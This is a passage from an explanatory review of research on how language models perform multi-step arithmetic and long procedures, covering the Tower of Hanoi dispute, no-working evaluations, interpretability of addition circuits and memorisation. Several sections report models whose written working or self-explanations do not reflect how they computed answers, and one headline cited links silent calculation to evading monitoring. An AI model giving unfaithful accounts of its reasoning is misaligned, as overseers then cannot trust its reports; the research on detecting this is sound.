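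When a message contained two actions instead of one, accuracy collapsed unless the model could write down the state in between.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim about long procedures comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around 8 disks, or 255 moves. They also wrote shorter reasoning near that point, although they had room for more.

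The researchers then added an algorithm to the prompt. Accuracy barely changed, so they concluded that the models had trouble both finding the steps and carrying them out.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Some models stopped partway through a long list of moves and gave keeping the answer short as the reason. Lawsen also pointed out that models had scored zero on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

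The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version. They note that the models had already mostly failed by the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves to solve.

Output limits explain much less. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, so the models failed well before they ran out of space. Shojaee and colleagues add that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Stopping early to save space would leave the list incomplete, but it wouldn't explain a wrong move near the start.

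Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The program prints 32,767 moves, but the model doesn't have to work out any of them. The standard solution is a common programming exercise, so this result is good evidence that the models know the procedure but no evidence that they can carry it out themselves.

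A constant error rate per move would also produce a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with 8 disks, which implies about 99.33% success per move. The table shows the share of puzzles it would solve at other sizes if that rate held.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 65% |
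| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A model can therefore go from solving most puzzles to solving almost none without getting worse at single moves. But the formula doesn't explain everything. A constant error rate per move would put the first mistake at about the same point with 10 disks as with 12, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks and before move 50 with 12.

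*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the puzzle itself, but splitting the answer into stages leaves the total number of moves unchanged, so pⁿ predicts a similar failure. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty.

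The experiment with the supplied algorithm is also less conclusive than it looks. A model that already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi gains nothing from reading the method again. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the result was the same for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. But the algorithm they supplied for it tries possible moves and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still had to search for a solution.

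In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a step-by-step strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, showing them only the current position. In most positions, the models almost never made a mistake. In the larger puzzles, though, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time, and different models had trouble with different moves.

Asking for such a move several times and taking the most common answer doesn't help. A majority of three attempts is wrong only 2.8% of the time if the model errs on 10% of attempts, but 64.8% of the time if it errs on 60%. Pushkin and Abbé had more success by having the model plan eight moves ahead and comparing plans made from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces a side (195 moves), while asking for single moves failed beyond 11 (143 moves).

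### How far newer models get

GPT-5's result of 2,176 steps dates from 2025, and newer models may well last longer on the same task. The more recent results measure different things. *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems whose individual steps are manageable for leading models, but GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of them and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. The models had to work out the procedure themselves, so the low scores could reflect poor planning as much as poor execution.

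*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides computer tasks into six segments, each of which may require many commands. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and passed all six in 47% of runs. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 74% and 16%. The averages are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power gives the overall pass rate by definition. The match with pⁿ is therefore not independent evidence of a constant error rate.

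In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short chains. Its score fell less when it worked in OpenAI's Codex tool, so these scores partly measure the software around the model. Models from late 2026 still do worse on long chains, but neither study measures how many arithmetic steps of a given procedure such a model can carry out.

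### Falling accuracy and memorisation

Errors add up as procedures get longer, as with GPT-4's longer sums in base 9, so a drop in accuracy with length isn't a sign of memorisation by itself. Success on long problems is more informative. With four operations to choose from, there are about 10⁵⁷ possible sequences of 95 steps, so a model that reliably solves random ones can't be recalling the answers. There are only 1,024 sequences of five steps, which gives about 100,000 problems if both inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10. A model could memorise the answers to all of them.

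The Tower of Hanoi is a weak test of whether a model is computing its moves or recalling them. It normally starts from the same position, and each number of disks has only one shortest solution. A model could have seen the 31 moves for 5 disks many times. Starting from a random arrangement of disks would make a memorised list useless.

If a model relied on stored sequences, its accuracy should be high up to the lengths common in its training data and drop sharply after that. A constant error rate per step can also produce a sharp drop, so an evaluator needs a second measurement. One option is to give the model positions from late in the reference run and ask for only the next step. If the model gets these right, its failures on the full run probably come from accumulated mistakes. If it gets them wrong, the late positions are themselves hard or unfamiliar.

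The two-point problem is easy to lengthen, but scoring only its final answer would be misleading. Each step of gradient descent takes about eight lines of working: two predictions, two errors, two slopes and two new parameters. Twelve steps take 96 lines, and a model that gets each line right 99% of the time would get all 96 right only 38% of the time. Yet gradient descent moves towards the best line from wherever it is, so early mistakes fade. If a model gets b = 0.26 instead of 0.5 after the first step and makes no other mistake, it reaches about w = 2.06 and b = 0.90 after a hundred steps, compared with 2.04 and 0.94 in the reference run.

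Raising the learning rate to 0.3 fixes this. Each step then overshoots, so w goes from 1 to 3.4, then to 0.85, then to about 3.53, and the swings slowly grow. An early error no longer fades, and a guess of w = 2, b = 1 is wrong at every step. Rounding differences grow too, so using a fixed number of decimals matters even more.

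## Separating the set-up from the arithmetic, and removing the written working

A model that gives the wrong loss may have used the wrong formula or made an arithmetic mistake. To tell these apart, an evaluator can ask for the expression and its value in separate questions. The table lists such questions for w after one step of the two-point problem.

| Version | What the model receives | Correct reply |
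|---|---|---|
| Full question | the points, starting line and learning rate | 1.8 |
| Set-up with numbers | the same, with a request for an unevaluated expression | 1 − 0.1 × ((1 − 3) + 2 × (2 − 5)) |
| Set-up with letters | the same, but with points (1, p) and (2, q) | 1 − 0.1 × ((1 − p) + 2 × (2 − q)) |
| Arithmetic | the finished expression | 1.8 |

A program evaluates the expressions, so the model's own arithmetic doesn't affect its set-up score. A model that updates w too early would make a set-up error by writing b as 0 − 0.1 × ((1.8 − 3) + (3.6 − 5)), which comes to 0.26. The version with letters is a stricter test of set-up, because a model that has recalled 1.8 could write any expression that equals it, but a formula in p and q has to work for every pair of values the program tries.

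### Which skill fails first

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, used these four versions of problems from GSM8K and from SVAMP, a set of word problems that each need a single operation. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. In one GSM8K problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The answer is 10, the expression is 12 × (50/60), and the version with letters is x × (y/60).

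When the models had to reply without written working, they were consistently better at writing GSM8K expressions than at evaluating them. On SVAMP, even the smallest models did well at the arithmetic, often better than at the set-up. So which skill was weaker depended on the length of the calculation. Subtracting two numbers is easier than working out which two to subtract, but a chain of several operations is harder to evaluate than to write down.

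Cheng and colleagues then allowed written working. Averaged over the four larger models, accuracy rose by 62.8 points on the full GSM8K questions and by 58.7 on the arithmetic. Set-up improved much less, by 17.6 points with numbers and 6.7 with letters. Written working made Llama-3-8B better at arithmetic than at set-up, reversing the earlier order. Its set-up with letters rose from 45.7% to 56.7%, while its arithmetic rose by 64.8 points, so its arithmetic must have started at 35.2% or lower and ended at 64.8% or higher.

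Without written working, part of the gap between the set-up and arithmetic versions comes from the format of the reply. A model can write an expression piece by piece without calculating anything, but in the arithmetic version it must have the value of the whole expression ready when it starts to write the number.

The scoring of the letter version has a smaller weakness. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether two formulas were equivalent, and it agreed with human judgments on 94% of 120 samples. In one error, it accepted y × 12 where the answer was (12/x) × y. With x = 3 and y = 2, the first gives 24 and the second gives 8, so a program that compared the two formulas at a few random values would have caught the error.

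Cheng and colleagues suggest that the drops in accuracy on variants such as GSM-Symbolic may come mostly from arithmetic errors. Phi-2's results fit that explanation, since its drop disappeared when it wrote code and an interpreter did the arithmetic.

Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to solve GSM8K problems by writing only equations. The equations used either numbers (for Weng's pay, 12/60 = 0.2, then 0.2 × 50 = 10), letters, or descriptive names such as "hourly_rate". They scored each reply twice, once on the model's own final answer and once on the answer a program computed from its equations.

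| Form of the equations | GSM8K, model's answer | GSM8K, program's result | GSM-Symbolic, model's answer | GSM-Symbolic, program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 67.9% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 65.7% |
| Letters | 52.5% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 57.8% |
| Descriptive names | 66.4% | 60.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |

With numbers, having a program do the arithmetic made almost no difference on GSM8K, so Chung and Toshniwal conclude that the main difficulty is writing the right equations. But these equations include every intermediate result, so they are a compact form of written working. The two studies therefore agree fairly well. Arithmetic limits these models when they must answer at once, and set-up matters more when they can write down each result.

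The program may also have missed some arithmetic errors. If the model wrote 12/60 = 0.3 and then 0.3 × 50 = 15, a program that evaluated each equation as written would also get 15. When the equations use letters instead of numbers, an early arithmetic error can't carry into the next equation. In that case, the program scored 6 points higher than the model on GSM8K and 11 points higher on GSM-Symbolic.

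With descriptive names on GSM8K, the model's own answers were, oddly, right more often than its equations. In at least 5.9% of the problems, it gave the correct answer after equations that led to a different result or that the program could not evaluate. The equations in those replies can't fully explain how the model got its answer.

### When the model may run code

If a model can run code, a correct loss shows that the model knows the procedure and the interpreter works, as with the short program for the Tower of Hanoi. Making the problem larger doesn't test the model's own arithmetic either, because a program that runs gradient descent for two steps will run it for two thousand if you change one number, and it will handle eight-digit inputs as easily as single digits.

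An evaluation therefore has to state whether tools were available. It should also record which replies used them, because a model may answer without its code interpreter, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did on long additions. A score that mixes replies with and without code doesn't separately measure the model's own arithmetic or its ability to solve problems with code.

The code is worth keeping because an evaluator can run it on other points and learning rates without asking the model again. These runs would reveal a program that updates w before computing the slope for b, or one that never takes a gradient step and instead calls a library function for the best-fitting line, which gives w = 2, b = 1.

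For practical work such as checking accounts, the score with tools is the one that matters. But an evaluator has to turn the tools off to find out whether the network itself can follow an update rule.

### Gradient descent in a single pass

A model with its tools turned off can still write out its working. The no-working test prevents this by making the model answer immediately. For gradient descent, researchers have worked out exactly how much a very simple network can compute under this restriction.

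Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, study a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with a single linear attention layer. An attention layer gives each earlier item in the input a score and adds up information from the items according to their scores. The input here is a set of n data points and a current list of d parameters. The layer can carry out a gradient step as follows:

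- The score for each data point is the prediction from the current parameters minus the target, which is the error.
- The layer multiplies each point's inputs by its error and adds up the results, which gives the gradient up to a constant factor.
- It subtracts a fixed multiple of that sum from the current parameters.

In the two-point problem, the scores would be −2 and −3, and the sums would be −8 and −5. The second step needs new errors, which depend on the updated parameters, and a single layer cannot go back and compute them.

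Huang and colleagues prove that this single step is the best such a layer can do without written working. They assume that the inputs and true parameters are drawn from a normal distribution and that the starting parameters are all zero. With n data points and d parameters, the best learning rate is then n / (n + d + 1). Substituting this rate into their error formula shows that, on average, the step leaves (d + 1) / (n + d + 1) of the initial squared error in the parameters. With 20 data points and 10 parameters, that is 11/31, or about 35%.

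If the same layer can write out the updated parameters and read them back, it can take another step each time. The number of steps needed for a very small error grows only with the logarithm of d. Huang and colleagues also prove that training can find this solution when the training examples include the parameters after every step. The trained layer can then run for more steps than the training examples contained, which suggests that it has learned a reusable procedure.

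*Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent* (Chen, Ganti and colleagues, ICML 2026) extends the construction from fitting a linear formula to training a neural network with N layers. The transformer that carries out the training still has only one layer. It writes out the intermediate results of each update and, at each point, attends only to the ones it needs. An earlier construction without written working used 2N + 4 layers for each update, so ten updates to a three-layer network would take 100 layers.

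The limit on sequential steps in a single pass carries over to language models, but these theorems don't mean that a language model can take only one gradient step without written working. Large models have many layers, and their attention isn't linear. The simplified layer also reads and writes each list of parameters whole, as exact numbers, whereas a language model has to handle digits.

Matching the result of several gradient steps doesn't prove that a network took those steps either. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to fit straight lines. Its error was about the same as after four gradient steps with a well-chosen learning rate, but the network seems too simple to carry out four steps using the known construction. It may have learned a different way to find a similar line, like the model that jumps to w =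 2, b = 1.

### How much models now solve at once

A correct immediate answer to a problem with several steps used to be good evidence of recall, because models could calculate so little without writing, but they can now do more. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and fixed answer formats to stop the models from writing any working.

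A curve fitted for each model relates its success rate to how long people take on a question. On its curve, GPT-5.5 has a 50% success rate on questions that take people about 3 minutes. Since 2019, this 50% point has doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

Another measure of difficulty is how much working a different model needs. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the length of the shortest working that led to a correct answer set the question's difficulty. When o3-mini needs about 1,500 tokens for a question, GPT-5.5 can answer it immediately half the time.

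The 3-minute figure doesn't transfer directly to numerical work. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, and a model estimated many of the human times. The times also assume that people have a calculator. A person with one can multiply two eight-digit numbers in a few seconds, so a question can count as very short and still require a lot of arithmetic from the model.

According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute published newer tests in December 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had reached about 6 minutes. These times are also estimates, and they are only for trained students doing mathematics, so they aren't on the same scale as the 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

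The clearest evidence that such answers can come from calculation comes from random arithmetic problems. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt generated expressions with 5 to 7 operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. One example is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), which equals 2,034, where // means divide and round down. More than 6 × 10¹³ such expressions are possible, far too many to memorise, yet Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.8% right when answering immediately.

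Greenblatt then added filler text, a count from 1 to 100, between the problem and the answer. In another version, the prompt contained the problem ten times.

| Model | Immediate answer | After counting to 100 | After ten copies of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

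On 907 fairly easy competition problems, adding a count to 300 as filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well, so the filler's content hardly mattered for this model. The extra tokens probably help because the network processes each one through all its layers and can use those positions for parts of the calculation. Because the filler is fixed in advance, the model can't write a result into it and continue from there, so it can do more work in parallel but gets no extra sequential steps.

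The gain can also distort the results of no-working tests. If the original questions have longer prompts than their variants, a recent model may do better on the originals for that reason alone. An evaluator should keep the amount of text before the answer the same for both.

### What an immediate answer can still show

Someone who knows the method can do one step of the two-point problem in well under 3 minutes, so a strong model could plausibly calculate it without writing anything. A correct immediate answer by itself therefore no longer suggests recall. The Zero-CoT Probe still works in principle, because it compares the original questions with copies that use different numbers. But if a model can calculate the answers to both without written working, both scores will approach 100% and the gap between them will close, as it did when Qwen2.5-Math could write out its working. Evaluators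 who use the probe on newer models will need harder questions.

Another sign of recall is accuracy that doesn't depend on difficulty. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 immediately solved 80% to 90% of the problems in several older competition sets, and that its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty. On the less familiar set of 907 problems, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Opus 4.5 itself rated the difficulty, but errors in its ratings are unlikely to explain why the relation appeared in one collection and not the other.

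The number of steps can serve as the difficulty rating for gradient descent. Suppose a tutorial prints the parameters after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, and an evaluator asks a model for each set of values without written working. A model that calculates should do much worse at 8 steps than at 1, while a model that has memorised the tutorial may do equally well at all four. A learning rate of 0.3 would keep the later values hard to guess.

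### Changing a number in the working

A model that is allowed written working can write steps that match the reference run even if its answer doesn't depend on them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two extremes for a problem with one intermediate value: stepwise reasoning, where the answer depends only on the value the model has written, and skip-step reasoning, where it depends only on the question. Both give the same answer when the written value is correct, so a reader can't tell from the working which one the model used.

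An evaluator can test whether a model uses its written working by changing a value in it. In the two-point problem, the evaluator changes the slope for w from −8 to −6 in a model's correct working, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. A model that uses the written slope gets w = 1.6. A model that ignores it or recites a memorised run gets 1.8. Checking the next line is better than checking the final answer, because with a learning rate of 0.1 the effect of the change fades over later steps.

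Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to do long multiplication by writing out every digit and carry. The trained model's accuracy was nearly perfect with this working, but without it the model began to fail when multiplying two three-digit numbers. Removing words such as "carry" while keeping the numbers reduced accuracy only slightly.

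Zhu and colleagues changed the first carry from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The model wrote 59,471 instead of the correct 59,451, which is what the schoolbook method gives with the changed carry. When they changed a carry from 0 to 9 in 7,967 times 1,000, the next digit changed as it should, but the model still wrote the original product. It had apparently learned to copy the number when multiplying by 1 and to ignore the digits it had just written. Shortcuts like this, mostly with 0 or 1, were the largest group among the cases where the answer didn't change as expected.

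This is strong evidence that a model can use the numbers it has written to get from one step of a calculation to the next. But the model had trained on tens of thousands of examples of this exact layout, so the result doesn't show how general-purpose models behave.

Jia and Mu (2026) ran a similar test on models without such training in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, cut off the rest and let the model continue. When they changed a number or an operation in GSM8K solutions, Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong final answer in only 3.9% of cases. When they changed numbers in solutions to a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems, this rose to 64.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%. The size of the change made little difference.

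Jia and Mu conclude that written working is mostly decorative on easy tasks and determines the answer on hard ones. For arithmetic, the claim about hard tasks is well supported. The claim about easy tasks is more doubtful, because a model that continues from an altered step can still recalculate that step from the question. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often. Llama-3-8B, which is similar in size to Gemma, can have solved at most 35% of GSM8K without working, so Gemma is unlikely to have already had the answer in most of the cases where the change did not affect its answer.

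Jia and Mu used a language model to judge whether each reply had ignored the altered step or corrected it, but these judgements don't reliably show which happened. Across all their tasks, the share of unaffected replies counted as ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions. Only the split between replies that followed the altered step and replies that didn't was stable.

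### Copied answers and easy questions

Some studies give the model a complete solution with an altered step and ask for the final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this test can measure whether the model copies a stated answer. GSM8K solutions usually end with a line that states the answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, including that line, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the line but kept the rest of the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

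Garcia also gave models correct working followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Jia and Mu largely avoid this problem when they change numbers, because they cut the solution off after the altered step.

Garcia proposes three controls:

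- Ask the question with no working at all, to see whether the model needs any.
- Record where the solution states its final answer.
- Alter steps at the beginning, middle and end, instead of at one position.

The question-only control becomes more important as models get better at answering immediately. If a model can solve the two-point problem without writing anything, its answer may stay the same however the working is changed, and the test doesn't show how the model would use working it needed. The evaluator then has to add steps or digits until the model can no longer answer immediately, before altering a value in the working.

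Jia and Mu point out that the test shows only how the answer depends on the text, even when the answer changes to match every altered value. The network may have produced a written value such as −8 in some way other than the multiplication written beside it. A model can also wrongly describe how it added two numbers even when its sum is right.

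## What the model's internals show

A network's written working can't establish how it arrived at a value such as −8, so researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes between reading the question and choosing the next token. Besides attention layers, a transformer has MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the information at each token. Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which outputs a single number.

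### Swapping activations

Researchers can read activations by training a probe, a simple program that predicts information such as the answer from the activations at one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3-8B. When the model added three numbers, some components seemed to point strongly to the right answer but had little effect on the output.

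Activation patching tests whether a component affects the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied it to four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters:

- Run the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and save its activations.
- Run it on another, such as 226 − 68, but replace the output of one component with the saved one.
- Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.

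The researchers repeated this for every component to find the circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. They then replaced the output of every component outside the circuit with its average. The circuit in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the result with every component averaged out and 1 is the result with the full model. They used only problems the model had solved, so the score applies only to sums it gets right.

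*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 13 models. The models tended to answer correctly on the problems where the circuit had the strongest effect.

### Many partial rules

In Llama3-8B, a probe could find the answer only from layer 16 onwards, at the last token before the reply. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to keep the circuit's score high. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responded to different pairs of numbers, and many showed simple patterns. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range.

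Each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern slightly more likely. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 contains 31 candidates. If other neurons promote numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and a second, overlapping range could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their sorting program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

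To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and the drop was usually smaller on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, they also switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a particular problem. Switching off 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off random heuristic neurons lowered it much less.

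The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. Their case against memorised answers is good, because there are about 500,000 additions with numbers and results up to 1,000 but only 3,200 important neurons, so each neuron must help with many sums. Their case against an algorithm is weaker. They defined the types of rule by hand, as they acknowledge, and a network running an unfamiliar algorithm might also contain neurons that respond to ranges and even numbers.

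### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose such an algorithm. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number a are close to a combination of nine values:

- a itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

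Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. Together with the straight line for a, the circles form what the paper calls a helix. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock.

For 36 + 59, each unit is a 36° turn on the circle with T = 10, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their total of 342° is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on this circle that a small error would change the answer, but the faster circles, such as T = 10, help determine the last digit.

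To test whether GPT-J uses the helix to represent numbers, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then patched in activations for the original number. The real activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. The nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

Most of the addition in GPT-J seems to happen in layers 14 to 18, where the MLPs turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the angles. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, which was the most accurate of the three models at 98%, compared with about 80% for the other two.

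The two accounts may describe the same mechanism. A neuron that reads the circle with T = 2 would respond to even numbers, and one that reads a circle with a longer period would respond to a range of numbers. Whether the neurons implement separate rules or parts of one algorithm depends largely on the step that nobody has isolated. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of how models do arithmetic an open problem.

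There is also evidence that models process each digit separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found distinct groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and could change one digit of the answer by intervening on its group. This held for models that read numbers digit by digit and models that read them whole.

### A correct description of a method the model did not use

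Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without written working. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another finds the last digit using a stored fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Interventions mostly support this account. When the researchers suppressed the signal that the first number ends in 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing the signal for the 9 gave 91, which fits no obvious rule.

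The model also uses its stored fact about 6 and 9 outside written sums, such as when it predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced this fact with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had therefore memorised a small table that it could apply in new settings.

When asked how it got 95, the model explained that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This correctly describes the schoolbook method, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the network. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

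A correct description of a procedure is therefore not evidence that the model used it. A model that had recalled w = 1.8 for the two-point problem could still describe the gradient step correctly. Nor can we always infer the method from a wrong answer. Forgetting the carry in 36 + 59 gives 85, but so does combining the correct last digit with an estimate of 88.

In another case, the model wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation. This is weaker evidence than the addition example because their method captures only a fraction of what happens in the network and could have missed the calculation.

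According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict what that model will do in similar cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can help predict a decision without describing how the network calculates. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can make models describe their internal workings accurately.

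### Removing weights linked to memorisation

If calculation relied on stored answers, damaging a model's memory should also damage its arithmetic. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo-2 7B. The paper measured curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. Directions that matter for many passages have high curvature when averaged over a large amount of text, while those that matter for only a few have almost none.

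The model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Removing the flatter directions from the MLP weights in three layers reduced this to 3.4%. The table shows how much of the model's original accuracy remained on different kinds of task.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
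| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one school maths problem, the edited model still set up the problem correctly and wrote the same working as before, down to the final sum of 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised the arithmetic problems themselves, or exact calculation may need directions in the weights that few other tasks use. They add that these directions could contain precise structure such as the helix.

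The experiment doesn't show that the model calculates by recalling stored facts. Arithmetic is a small part of ordinary text, so even a genuine addition algorithm could look flat when averaged over all of it. Arithmetic is also easier to disrupt than most tasks, since a slight disturbance can change a digit and make the whole answer wrong. If the model stored sums the way it stores passages, we would expect its arithmetic to collapse along with its recitation, but it kept about two-thirds or more of its arithmetic accuracy.

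A further test could compare common and rare sums of the same size. The edit did the most damage to rare kinds of fact, with accuracy on companies' chief executives falling by 78%. If sums are stored like facts, the edit should also lower accuracy more on rare sums than on common ones.

### Networks trained only to calculate

Researchers can control what a network has seen by training a small one from scratch. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, did this with a network of 701,000 parameters and binary numbers from 0 to 127. They trained it on three-quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network learned addition in under 50 passes through the data and multiplication in about 250, and it was almost as accurate on the unseen pairs as on the training pairs.

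A control experiment kept the addition problems but replaced every answer with random digits, so the network could only memorise them. After 1,000 passes through the training data, it had learned 87.8% of the training answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs had not improved. The network probably had room for the remaining answers, since the full set contains about 98,000 bits and the network could store 2.5 million bits at 3.6 bits per weight, but memorising was much slower than learning to add.

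Accuracy on unseen pairs is the more direct evidence that the network did not just memorise sums, and the control shows how differently training goes when the network can only memorise. Neither result identifies the method the network uses, but Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that it converts the digits into a magnitude, calculates with that and converts the result back, instead of carrying digit by digit. The test pairs came from the same range as the training pairs, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the method works for longer numbers.

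Multiplying longer numbers is much harder to learn. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. With standard training, it got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the full products. It never learned most of the middle digits, which depend on the most partial products. A 12-layer network did no better.

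The missing piece was the running sum for each column, which is the total of that column's products plus the carry. For 12 × 34:

- units: 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8
- tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1
- hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4

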